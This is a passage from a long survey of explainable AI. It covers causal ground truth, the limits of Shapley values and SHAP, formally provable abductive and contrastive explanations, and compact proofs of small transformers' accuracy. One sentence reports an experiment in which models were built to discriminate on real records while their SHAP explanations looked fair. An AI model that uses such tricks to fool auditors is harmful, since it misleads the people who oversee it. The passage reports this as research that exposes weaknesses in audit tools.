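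The best reply to Krishnan is Doshi-Velez and Kim's point that nobody can fully specify some goals. A lender, for example, can measure refusal rates only for groups it has thought to compare. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk would have passed an accuracy test on the hospital's records. Someone had to look at what the model had learned about asthma, and know how doctors treated those patients, to see the danger. Krishnan's argument works well for goals people can measure directly, and she doesn't claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

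### One ground truth or many good answers?

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts explanation monism, which holds that there is only one true explanation of a thing, with pluralism, which allows several. Pluralists argue that what explains something to one person may not explain it to another, because people know different things. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) calls the search for a good explanation an "ill-defined problem" because what counts as good depends on who receives the explanation, what they want to do and their circumstances.

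Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that a ground truth does exist and that researchers disagree because they have neglected it. He identifies it with the causal model of whatever system the question is about. He uses Judea Pearl's formalism, in which a causal model has four parts:

- V, the variables that the model accounts for
- U, background variables whose causes lie outside it
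- F, equations that give each variable in V from its causes
- P(U), the probabilities of the background variables' values

In the lending example, V includes the score and the decision, and F includes the scoring formula. Someone with the full causal model can work out what data to expect, what would happen if somebody changed a variable, and what would have happened in a past case if something had been different.

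Karimi proves two theorems about six questions, including what factors generate the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, and why a decision would differ for another input. His sufficiency theorem is that, under standard assumptions, the true causal model answers all six accurately and completely. His necessity theorem is that a model that differs from the true one in any equation, or in P(U), fails on at least one.

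Both theorems follow almost immediately from Karimi's definitions and assumptions. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model exactly, so the true model necessarily provides such answers. For the necessity theorem, he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. A model that differs from the true one must then give at least one wrong answer. The theorem states only this, and doesn't show that any particular question requires the whole causal model. For example, the lender can calculate the score of 14 without knowing why people miss payments.

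Karimi denies that this is a tautology. He compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which people rarely have but which defines the target for the classifiers they build. This is a reasonable defence of choosing a definition, but anyone who rejects the definition, such as a pluralist who thinks a complete answer must also suit the asker, can accept both proofs and still disagree with him.

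Karimi has a stronger case when people want to act on an explanation. He gives the example of telling a rejected loan applicant that more education would have led to approval. Getting a degree takes years and affects a person's salary, so advice that assumes only one feature changes may be impossible to follow or may not work. The same problem arises with questions about the past. Suppose the applicant missed her payment because her employer cut her hours, which also reduced her income from 4 to 3. If she had kept her hours, she would have scored 16 + 2 = 18, not 14. The lender can't learn this from the formula, because the answer depends on what caused the figures in her file.

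Monists can also reply that having many questions doesn't make the answers a matter of taste. Suppose the lender told the applicant that she hadn't been a customer for long enough. She might easily understand and accept this, but it would be false, since a third year would have brought her only to 9. Some pluralists have trouble ruling out such an answer. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) proposes dropping the idea that an explanation has to be the correct one. Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a company could choose explanations to discourage people from contesting a decision.

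The pluralists' best reply is Miller's argument that finding the causes of something is not the same as explaining it. The lender has a complete causal model of how the score leads to the decision, but this doesn't determine whether its explanation should mention the applicant's income or her missed payment. That depends on whether she is comparing herself with her sister or with her own application a year ago. Similarly, engineers have every weight in a neural network, and so an exact causal model of its computation, but they still want an explanation.

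Karimi accepts much of this. He writes that people can't follow billions of small steps, so researchers need to group them into variables that people understand. He also grants that no single choice of variables is correct for everyone, and that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the person wants to do with it.

The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. Once someone has chosen a question and a set of variables, the causal facts determine which answers are true, and the asker's purpose determines which of those answers is worth giving. They still disagree about the choice of variables. In the lending example, income and missed payments are already given as variables. In a neural network, researchers have to decide how to group the units, and two different groupings might both correctly predict the effects of interventions. Karimi would then have to justify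 calling one of them the ground truth or accept that there can be more than one.

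## Do Shapley values explain a prediction?

The lender could tell the rejected loan applicant that, compared with the average applicant, she lost 4 points for her income and 3 for her missed payment. Her score is a sum with a separate term for each feature, so dividing up the 7 points is easy. In most models the features interact, and it isn't obvious how much of the output to credit to each. Shapley values are a popular way to decide, partly because of a theorem that no other way of dividing the credit meets certain reasonable conditions. In the lender's case, the usual calculation of Shapley values gives the same −4 and −3.

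### Sharing a payoff

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what people earn together. Suppose Ann can earn $6 alone and Ben $2, but together they earn $12. If Ann starts and Ben joins her, each adds $6. If Ben starts, he adds $2 and Ann adds $10. Shapley's rule averages over the two orders, which gives Ann $8 and Ben $4.

In general, a game has a set N of n players and a value function v, which assigns a worth v(S) to every group S of players and 0 to the empty group. Player i's Shapley value is

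φᵢ = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where S is the group of players who come before i in that order. The rule satisfies four axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to what everyone earns together | Σφᵢ = v(N) |
| Symmetry | Players who add the same amount to every group get the same share | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S without i and j, then φᵢ = φⱼ |
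| Dummy | A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ = 0 |
| Additivity | A player's share of two combined games is the sum of the shares in each | φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w) |

By the uniqueness theorem, no other rule satisfies all four axioms. One proof splits a game into simple games. In each simple game, a particular group earns a fixed amount if all its members take part, and nothing otherwise. Ann and Ben's game splits into three of these, worth 6 for Ann, 2 for Ben and 4 for the two together. In each simple game, the dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside the group, while symmetry and efficiency make the members share the amount equally. By additivity, each player's payout is the sum of their shares, so Ann gets 6 + 2 and Ben gets 2 + 2.

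The proof depends on additivity, since other rules are possible without it. Additivity is also the hardest axiom to defend. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

### From players to features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's features as the players. The payoff is the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output, and each feature's Shapley value is its share of that difference. Others had already applied Shapley values to models. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing attribution methods have the same form, a sum with one number per feature, and proved a uniqueness theorem for all methods of that form. They called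 their method SHAP.

Their theorem uses three properties in place of Shapley's axioms, and only Shapley values have all three. Local accuracy means that the features' numbers, added to a starting value, give the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its number does not fall.

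The theorem assumes that the game is already defined. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a fixed value function among its assumptions and notes that the choice of that function remains open. For Ann and Ben, the value function records what they can earn. For a model, somebody has to decide what output to expect when some features are absent. Ben can be left out of the game, but most models can't calculate an output from a record with no income in it.

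There are two common ways to fill the gap. Let x_S stand for the values of the known features and X for a randomly chosen record.

- Conditioning averages the output over records that share the known values: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Independent replacement keeps the known values and fills in the rest from random records, even if the combination is unrealistic: E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

With either conditioning or independent replacement, subtracting the average output gives a value function that is 0 when no features are known. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning. Because this is hard to calculate, they approximated it by independent replacement. The two methods agree if the features are statistically independent, but otherwise they can give different answers.

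### One prediction, two divisions

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. A model takes two features, x₁ and x₂, and outputs x₁. In the data, the two features are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally common. The average output is therefore 0.5, and the output for the input (1, 1) is 1. Shapley values divide the difference, 0.5, between the two features.

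| | Independent replacement | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

With independent replacement, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing. With conditioning, knowing the first feature also gives the value of the second, so the first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so each averages 0.25.

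Independent replacement shows which inputs the program uses. Changing only x₂ would not affect the output. Conditioning shows how much an observer can learn about the output from each value, which is as much from x₂ as from x₁. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same difference in health records from 25,535 people. Their model predicted death within five years without using body mass index. Independent replacement gave body mass index no credit, but conditioning gave it some, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

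Giving 0.25 to a feature that the model ignores doesn't break the dummy axiom because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the axiom is about the value function v and not the model f. With conditioning, knowing x₂ raises the expected output, so x₂ is not a dummy. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee zero for features the model doesn't use, though a reader who learns that useless features provably get nothing will probably think it does.

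Janzing and colleagues think independent replacement is the right definition and not just an approximation. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, so the way to measure an input's effect is to change it and leave the others alone. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) had used conditioning for models built from decision trees, and cited the uniqueness theorem as a "strong motivation" for SHAP, though the theorem supports independent replacement equally well. According to Janzing and colleagues, the developers had switched that part of the software to independent replacement by late 2019.

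Independent replacement also has a serious problem, because it runs the model on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data. A second model whose output is x₂ would agree with the first on every real record, yet its Shapley values would be 0 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0. Kumar and colleagues object that such values depend on how a model treats records unlike any it was trained on. They cite an experiment by Dylan Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real records but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the models' SHAP explanations looked fair.

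Conditioning treats the two models alike, but its results depend on which features are included. If the data had a third column identical to the other two, each feature would get about 0.17 instead of 0.25, although no prediction had changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different figures. They also discuss a fix by Christopher Frye and others that uses causal knowledge. If x₁ causes x₂, this method can count only the orders in which x₁ comes first, which gives 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. To do this, it drops the symmetry axiom.

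Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. Loan applicants want to know about the lender's model, so their explanation should be "true to the model", which means using independent replacement. In a test on real loan records, setting the features with the highest Shapley values to their averages lowered the predicted risk of default much faster when the ranking came from independent replacement. This was bound to happen because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the prediction by exactly that feature's Shapley value under independent replacement.

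Their other test is more informative. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Their model tended to use only one gene from a correlated group. A biologist looking for causes would want to test the whole group, and conditioning ranked more of the 40 genes near the top.

### Credit for a feature unrelated to the outcome

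A feature that the model does use can also mislead. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that has to recover a signal of 1 or −1. Suppose 1 means a patient is ill. One feature, x₁, is the signal plus noise, and the other, x₂, is just the noise. Nobody could diagnose a patient from x₂ alone, but the best model is x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and is always right. A feature like x₂, which improves predictions but is unrelated to the outcome, is called a suppressor variable.

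Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

In the simple case, suppose the noise is −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5 with equal probability. For an ill patient with a noise of 3, x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3 and the output is 1. The average output is 0. Independent replacement gives x₁ a value of 4 and x₂ a value of −3. With conditioning, an x₁ of 4 alone leaves both diagnoses equally likely, because it could be 1 + 3 or −1 + 5. The same is true of x₂ alone, but together they determine the diagnosis, so each gets 0.5. Both methods give x₂ a nonzero value, even though it is unrelated to the diagnosis.

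Haufe and colleagues worry that people may draw the wrong conclusions from this. A doctor who sees that age is important to a model may take it for a sign of the disease. An auditor who finds that a hiring model gives weight to sex may conclude that the model discriminates, when it may be using sex to remove the influence of sex from another feature. Haufe and colleagues propose that methods used for such purposes should mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) had already defined importance this way and found that many popular methods did poorly by that standard.

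One can reply that x₂ does matter to the model. Raising x₂ alone by 1 lowers the output by 1, and without x₂ the model's prediction for this patient would be a guess, so an explanation that is true to the model should include it. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses, but object that users want to know why the model uses a feature, which depends on how the data arose. Using a simpler model doesn't avoid this problem, because a doctor could see the weights of x₁ − x₂ and still misread them in the same way.

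A different value function gives a different result. Wilming and colleagues also tried one that multiplies each known feature's weight by its correlation with the outcome and adds up the products. Since x₂ has no correlation with the outcome, its Shapley value is then zero, and the axioms still hold. But the analysis covers only a linear model with two features, and real suppressors are seldom completely unrelated to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues don't know what Shapley value a slightly related suppressor should get.

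### Which way should the applicant change?

A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a Shapley value would mislead her. The model outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x is its only feature and follows a standard normal distribution. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, while the average score is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. Any change to x would lower this person's score, because 2 is the maximum, yet the positive value seems to be a reason to increase x.

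*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind about methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it gives the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which can be a set of records or a single reference input. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone. SHAP with independent replacement has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a line from a reference input to the actual one.

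In their setting, a user sees only the attribution for one input and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is

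specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, so nobody can be sure of doing better than that.

One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Suppose an applicant has an income of 3 and the baseline is someone with an income of 6. Two models each give 10 points at 3 and 12 points at 6. Near 3, one model's score rises with income, while the other's falls before rising later. Completeness fixes the attribution at 10 − 12 = −2 for both models, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning slightly more would help.

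The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the small range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes ones that behave as each hypothesis requires near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

The theorem doesn't cover linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods describe correctly. A user who knows more about the data or the training may also rule out enough models to do better than chance. The proof doesn't cover SHAP with conditioning, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for it.

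A worst case could be rare in practice, so they also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. For each network, they moved features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range and checked whether the output changed as the attributions would lead a user to expect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler methods such as the slope of the output sometimes did much better, but on images no method clearly beat chance.

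The researchers took a larger attribution as a sign that increasing the feature would raise the output. To predict whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, they looked only at how far the attribution was from zero. SHAP is defined as a comparison of the output with a baseline, so it can be defended as never meant to predict the effect of a small change, but this defense rules out two common uses of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then running the model on changed inputs. In one example with ten features and an assumed limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the models that react to a small change, without any false alarms.

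### A feature that settles the result and gets no credit

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva compare Shapley values with abductive explanations, the smallest sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction. They count a feature as relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and show that for some models Shapley values give an irrelevant feature more credit than a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) adds that earlier critics had looked mainly at tools that approximate Shapley values, whereas this objection applies to the exact values.

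An invented example shows how this can happen. A lender charges $100 to anyone with a guarantor. Without a guarantor, people with savings pay nothing and people without savings pay $400. Half of the applicants have a guarantor and half have savings, independently of each other, so the average fee is $150, and conditioning and independent replacement give the same result. One applicant has both. He pays $100 because he has a guarantor, and his savings make no difference.

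The Shapley values average each feature's contribution over the two possible orders. If the guarantor comes first, the expected fee falls from $150 to $100, and the savings then change nothing. If the savings come first, the expected fee falls from $150 to $50, and the guarantor then raises it to $100. The guarantor's contributions are −50 and +50, which average to 0. The contributions of the savings are 0 and −100, which average to −50, so the savings get all the credit even though they made no difference once he had a guarantor.

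A defender of Shapley values can reply that they correctly answer a different question, namely how much each feature contributes to the applicant's fee being $50 below average. Having a guarantor lowers the fee for people in general but raises it for people with savings, and the guarantor's Shapley value is zero because these effects cancel. The zero would mislead only someone who took it to mean that the guarantor didn't matter, but people do read zeros this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

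The argument also leaves open how often such cases arise in practice. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) states that the evidence in the earlier paper came from listing every function of a few features, an approach that doesn't extend to larger models. It also mentions proposals to combine Shapley values with abductive explanations. One could, for example, keep Shapley's axioms and change only the game, giving a group of features a worth of 1 if they guarantee the fee and 0 otherwise. In the lender's case, the guarantor would then get 1 and the savings 0.

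### Would a ranking be safer?

Ignoring the numbers and using only the order of the features also has limits. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other, which is unrelated to the sums that Bilodeau and colleagues call complete.

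The two models in Janzing's example, which output x₁ and x₂, fit the data equally well, and a lender who retrained the system might get either. A faithful ranking must put x₁ first for one model and x₂ first for the other, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. A ranking can't meet both requirements unless it allows ties, which completeness forbids.

The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Whether the result matters depends on what the explanation is for. A rejected applicant wants to know about the model that rejected her, so she doesn't need a ranking that would stay the same if the model were retrained. A biologist deciding which genes to test does need one, and should treat a tie between correlated genes as useful information.

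The same project includes a Lean-verified formula, 1/(1 − ρ²), for how unevenly one family of tree-based models divides credit between features with correlation ρ. Lean can check that the formula follows from its assumptions, but not that it matches real models. Experiments showed that it needed an extra factor, α, to match them, so the project also includes a corrected version, 1/(1 − αρ²).

### Do the axioms justify the word "explanation"?

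Lundberg and Lee's theorem gives a reason to prefer Shapley values once the value function is fixed, because any additive method that gives different numbers must lack one of their three properties. But the theorem doesn't establish that the numbers explain the prediction. For the same model and input, the values 0.5 and 0 satisfy the axioms under one value function, and 0.25 and 0.25 satisfy them under another, so the axioms can't show which pair explains the output.

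The axioms also require the output to be divided among the features when it has no separate parts. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. Inputs of 10 and 0.1 give an output of 1, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Inputs of 1 and 1 give the same output and the same Shapley values. The values add up to the output, as the efficiency axiom requires, but they don't distinguish the two cases.

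There is a better case for calling Shapley values explanations when the question is contrastive. Kumar and colleagues note that they can answer why the output is this value rather than the average. This fits Miller's account of how people explain things, but the average may be a poor point of comparison. In Janzing's example, the average output is 0.5, which the model never produces. Averaging over all orderings of the features also mixes many different contrasts, while people usually want one or two that suit their purpose.

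The lender can avoid both problems by choosing the comparison first. With the applicant's sister as the baseline, the Shapley values attribute the whole difference in their scores to the missed payment. But that is the only difference between the sisters, so the lender could get the same result without the uniqueness theorem by subtracting one score from the other.

If the sisters differed in several features that interacted, the lender would need a rule for dividing the difference in outputs among those features, and Shapley's is a reasonable one. The applicant could then treat the result as an explanation of how the two outputs differ. But the lender would have to tell her the baseline and how the calculation handled absent features, because the meaning of the numbers depends on both.

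## Can an explanation be proved correct?

The lender told the rejected loan applicant that her income and her missed payment were enough to determine the decision. Anyone with the formula can prove this. Adnan Darwiche, Alexey Ignatiev, Joao Marques-Silva and others have developed an approach to explanation based on claims like this one. They write the model as a set of constraints and use a program to prove that an explanation holds for every possible input, instead of testing it on a sample.

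### Why, and why not

The lender's answer is an abductive explanation, so it guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. The set of features is "smallest" only in the sense that leaving any of them out would lose the guarantee. Darwiche calls such a set a sufficient reason. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, define it as a smallest set S of features for which

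κ(x) = c for every input x that agrees with v on S

where κ is the model, v is the input in question and c is its prediction. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that someone could change, leaving the rest alone, to get a different prediction.

Suppose that a model outputs 1 if "(a and b) or c" is true and 0 otherwise, and that a, b and c are all true.

| Kind | Sets | Why |
|---|---|---|
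| Abductive | {a, b} and {c} | Either one makes the whole statement true, whatever the rest is |
| Contrastive | {a, c} and {b, c} | To get a 0, c has to become false, and so does a or b |

The two families determine each other. A set "hits" another if they have a member in common. To hit both {a, b} and {c}, a set needs c and either a or b, so the smallest sets that hit both are {a, c} and {b, c}. To hit both {a, c} and {b, c}, a set needs either c or both a and b, which gives back {c} and {a, b}.

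This works for any classifier. If the fixed features include none of the features in some contrastive explanation, those features are all free to change, so the prediction can change. If the fixed features include at least one from every contrastive explanation, the free features don't contain a complete one, so changing them can't alter the prediction. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proved the result, and *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the proof builds on earlier work by Raymond Reiter. In the loan applicant's case, changing her income alone could reverse the refusal, and so could changing her missed payments alone. The smallest set that includes a feature from each contrastive explanation is therefore income and missed payments, the pair the lender gave her.

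Ignatiev and colleagues also combine the two kinds of explanation into one that specifies what to change, what has to stay the same and what no longer matters. For example, if the applicant had no missed payment and the same income, she would score at least 12, so the lender would approve her however long she had been a customer. An ordinary counterfactual applies only if everything else about her stays the same.

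### How a program finds one

A solver is a program that decides whether any values satisfy a list of constraints. To find an abductive explanation, researchers give it the model and the requirement that the prediction be different, and then proceed as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature and ask the solver whether any input that matches the fixed features gets a different prediction.
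3. If such an input exists, fix the feature again and keep it in the explanation. If not, leave it free for good.
4. Go on to the next feature until none is left.

For "(a and b) or c", suppose the program tries freeing a first. The output stays 1 because c is fixed at 1, so the program drops a, then drops b for the same reason. Freeing c as well would allow the output to be 0, so the program keeps c and returns {c}. If it had started with c, it would have returned {a, b}. The explanation depends on the order in which the program tries the inputs, and it may not be the shortest.

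The solver doesn't have to try every input. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tiny network that has three inputs between 0 and 1. For the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46. If the first input can vary from 0 to 1 while the other two stay fixed, arithmetic on the upper and lower limits of each unit shows that class 1 scores between 15 and 22 and class 2 between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the last two inputs are enough to guarantee class 2. Overlapping ranges would not have settled the question, because class 1's highest score and class 2's lowest might never occur together. In that case, a verifier, a solver built for networks, splits the problem into cases and calculates narrower ranges for each.

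### How large a model can be

How hard it is to prove an explanation correct depends on the model. NP-complete problems are a large family of equally hard problems, and nobody knows a method for solving them that is guaranteed to stay fast as the problems get larger.

| Model | Finding one abductive explanation | Finding the shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Fast | Fast |
| Decision tree | Fast | NP-complete |
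| Neural network | One NP-complete check per feature | Believed to be harder still |

The last column comes from *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). The problem is easy for a linear classifier because the program can rank the features by how strongly they support the result, then take them in that order until the remaining features can't reverse the result.

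Ignatiev and colleagues explained 3,755 predictions on 21 datasets with up to 60 features. For models that combine 50 small decision trees per class, an abductive explanation took 1.5 seconds to compute on average and contained 9 features. Their neural networks had only 24 hidden units and at most 1,121 parameters, and the explanations for these networks contained about 20 features.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) covers much larger image networks, with up to 230,000 units and 17 million parameters. For the largest network, the standard procedure took about four hours to explain each handwritten digit and over seven hours for each colour photograph. The explanations of the digits contained 452 of the 784 pixels on average. The verifier ran out of time on each of these pixels, so the program kept them without having shown that any was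 necessary.

De Palma and colleagues therefore propose to report such pixels separately. On average, over only three images, their version took 74 minutes per digit, found 207 pixels where a change could alter the prediction, and left 249 undecided. The guarantee covers only brightness changes of up to 0.25 in the free pixels.

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging units that behave alike to make a smaller network. They build it so that any set of features that is enough to determine its prediction is also enough to determine the original network's. If they can't confirm a set using the smaller network, they enlarge the network and try again. The networks in all this work are still far smaller than a large language model.

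### What the guarantee covers

"Whatever the other features are" includes combinations that never occur. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and a model outputs 1 only if both are 1. Either feature would settle the prediction for any real record, but the abductive explanation has to include both to rule out an input of 1 and 0, which never occurs. Researchers can give the solver such facts about the data as constraints, but then the guarantee depends on whether those facts are true. For images, nobody can write down the constraints that separate photographs from random dots. Allowing only small changes to each pixel, as De Palma and colleagues do, excludes most unrealistic images, but the guarantee then covers only images close to the original.

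The guarantee also covers too little, because the loan applicant's explanation applies only to people with an income of exactly 3 and exactly one missed payment, though someone with an income of 2.9 would fare no better. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, make this objection and extract more general conditions from the solver's proof. For the lender, one such condition could be that 4 × income − 6 × missed payments is below 7. Since years as a customer add at most 3 points, this guarantees a refusal, and it shows how the two features trade off. For a network that predicts heart attacks from 13 features, the conditions initially had about 51 inequalities. One setting reduced them to about 4, but for larger networks the same reduction exceeded its two-hour limit.

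Length is a problem for exact methods in general. In *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) derive explanations from the regions where a network behaves like a linear formula. They point out that even a complete explanation is of little use to a person if it has thousands of steps.

A single decision can also have a great many correct explanations. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reports that one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons under a single decision tree, and some were very dissimilar. Someone has to choose among them, and could deliberately choose a misleading one. Suppose a lender refuses everyone from a certain district, and also everyone who has both a low income and a missed payment. An applicant who meets all three conditions is like the case where a, b and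 c are all true. If the lender's program tries removing the district first, the other two conditions still guarantee a refusal, so it drops the district and reports only her income and missed payment. This explanation is provably correct, but it conceals the rule about the district.

The contrastive explanations would expose it. She couldn't get approved without moving, so both include the district. In general, a feature that appears in some abductive explanation also appears in some contrastive one. Another remedy is to summarise all the sufficient reasons in one formula, which Darwiche calls the complete reason. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) shows how to derive this formula for decision trees. For this applicant, the complete reason would be the lender's whole rule.

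### Settling for a high probability

To get shorter explanations, many researchers have weakened the guarantee. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the usual definition, in which a set S of features is enough if

Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

Here f is the model, x is the input in question and z is a random input that agrees with x on S. With δ = 1, this is essentially the original guarantee, except that it ignores inputs that never occur. If a, b and c are independent and each is true half the time, then "(a and b) or c" is true in 75% of the cases where a is true. So at δ = 0.75, a alone is an explanation, and so is b alone.

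Someone now has to choose δ and the distribution of z, and choosing the distribution raises the same difficulties as it does for Shapley values. The search also becomes harder, because learning another fact can lower the probability. Suppose a lender approves everyone without debts, and approves people with debts only if they have a job and a house. Again, half of applicants have debts, half have a job, and half have a house. Learning that an applicant has debts then lowers the probability of approval from 62.5% to 25%.

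Because of this, dropping one feature at a time can return more facts than needed. Take an approved applicant with debts, a job and a house, and let δ be 0.6. Without the job, the probability of approval falls to 50%, so the program keeps the job, and it keeps the house for the same reason. It then drops the debts and returns the job and the house. But no facts are needed at this δ, since the probability is 62.5% with none fixed. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) studies such relaxed explanations. Bassan, Huang and Katz credit it with proving that, even for a decision tree, finding one from which no facts can be removed is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as an NP-complete problem.

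Bassan, Huang and Katz show that this difficulty doesn't arise for explanations of a model's general behaviour. An extra feature can never lower the probability averaged over all inputs, so dropping features one by one works again. When the average is taken over a fixed dataset, the method is fast even for neural networks. The result doesn't apply to explanations of single decisions, such as why a particular applicant was refused.

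### Proofs about a whole model

A proof can also be about a model's overall performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model makes such a proof shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

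Gross and colleagues examined the weights and found that the attention the models give a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in its size. The models then copy the numbers that got the most attention. The researchers turned this account into 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on accuracy. Most of each proof is a calculation on the model's weights, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations in that calculation.

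| What the proof checks | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| All 16.8 million sequences | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Pairs of numbers, assuming the worst about the third | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first proof requires no understanding of the model. The second relies on a theorem that a model of this design gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right. The third uses the whole account of how the model works. Wherever that account is incomplete, the proof assumes that the unexplained part lowers accuracy as much as possible, which is why its guarantee is so far below the true accuracy.

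Better understanding improved the guarantee even when the proof stayed the same length. Using the observation that some parts of the calculation barely vary raised the guarantee of the shortest proof in the table from 34.9% to 70.2%. Guarantees also tended to be tighter for models that matched the simplified account of attention more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations of a model's mechanism, because an accurate explanation should give a tight guarantee and a simple one should give a short proof.

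Noise makes it hard to prove explanations of larger models correct. A simplified account of a network introduces small errors at each step, which mostly cancel out in practice. A hundred random errors of +1 or −1 typically add up to about 10, but without information about their pattern, a proof has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues separately simplified each of the matrices used to compute attention, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why the errors cancel, and suggest that future work account for the typical error instead of the worst case.

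### Arguments that give up certainty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep advanced AI under control, funded that project and works on heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity from the structure of a calculation, for example by assuming that two parts are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. Such an argument can be wrong, and a new argument can overturn it.

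ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a model that does something catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability only by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

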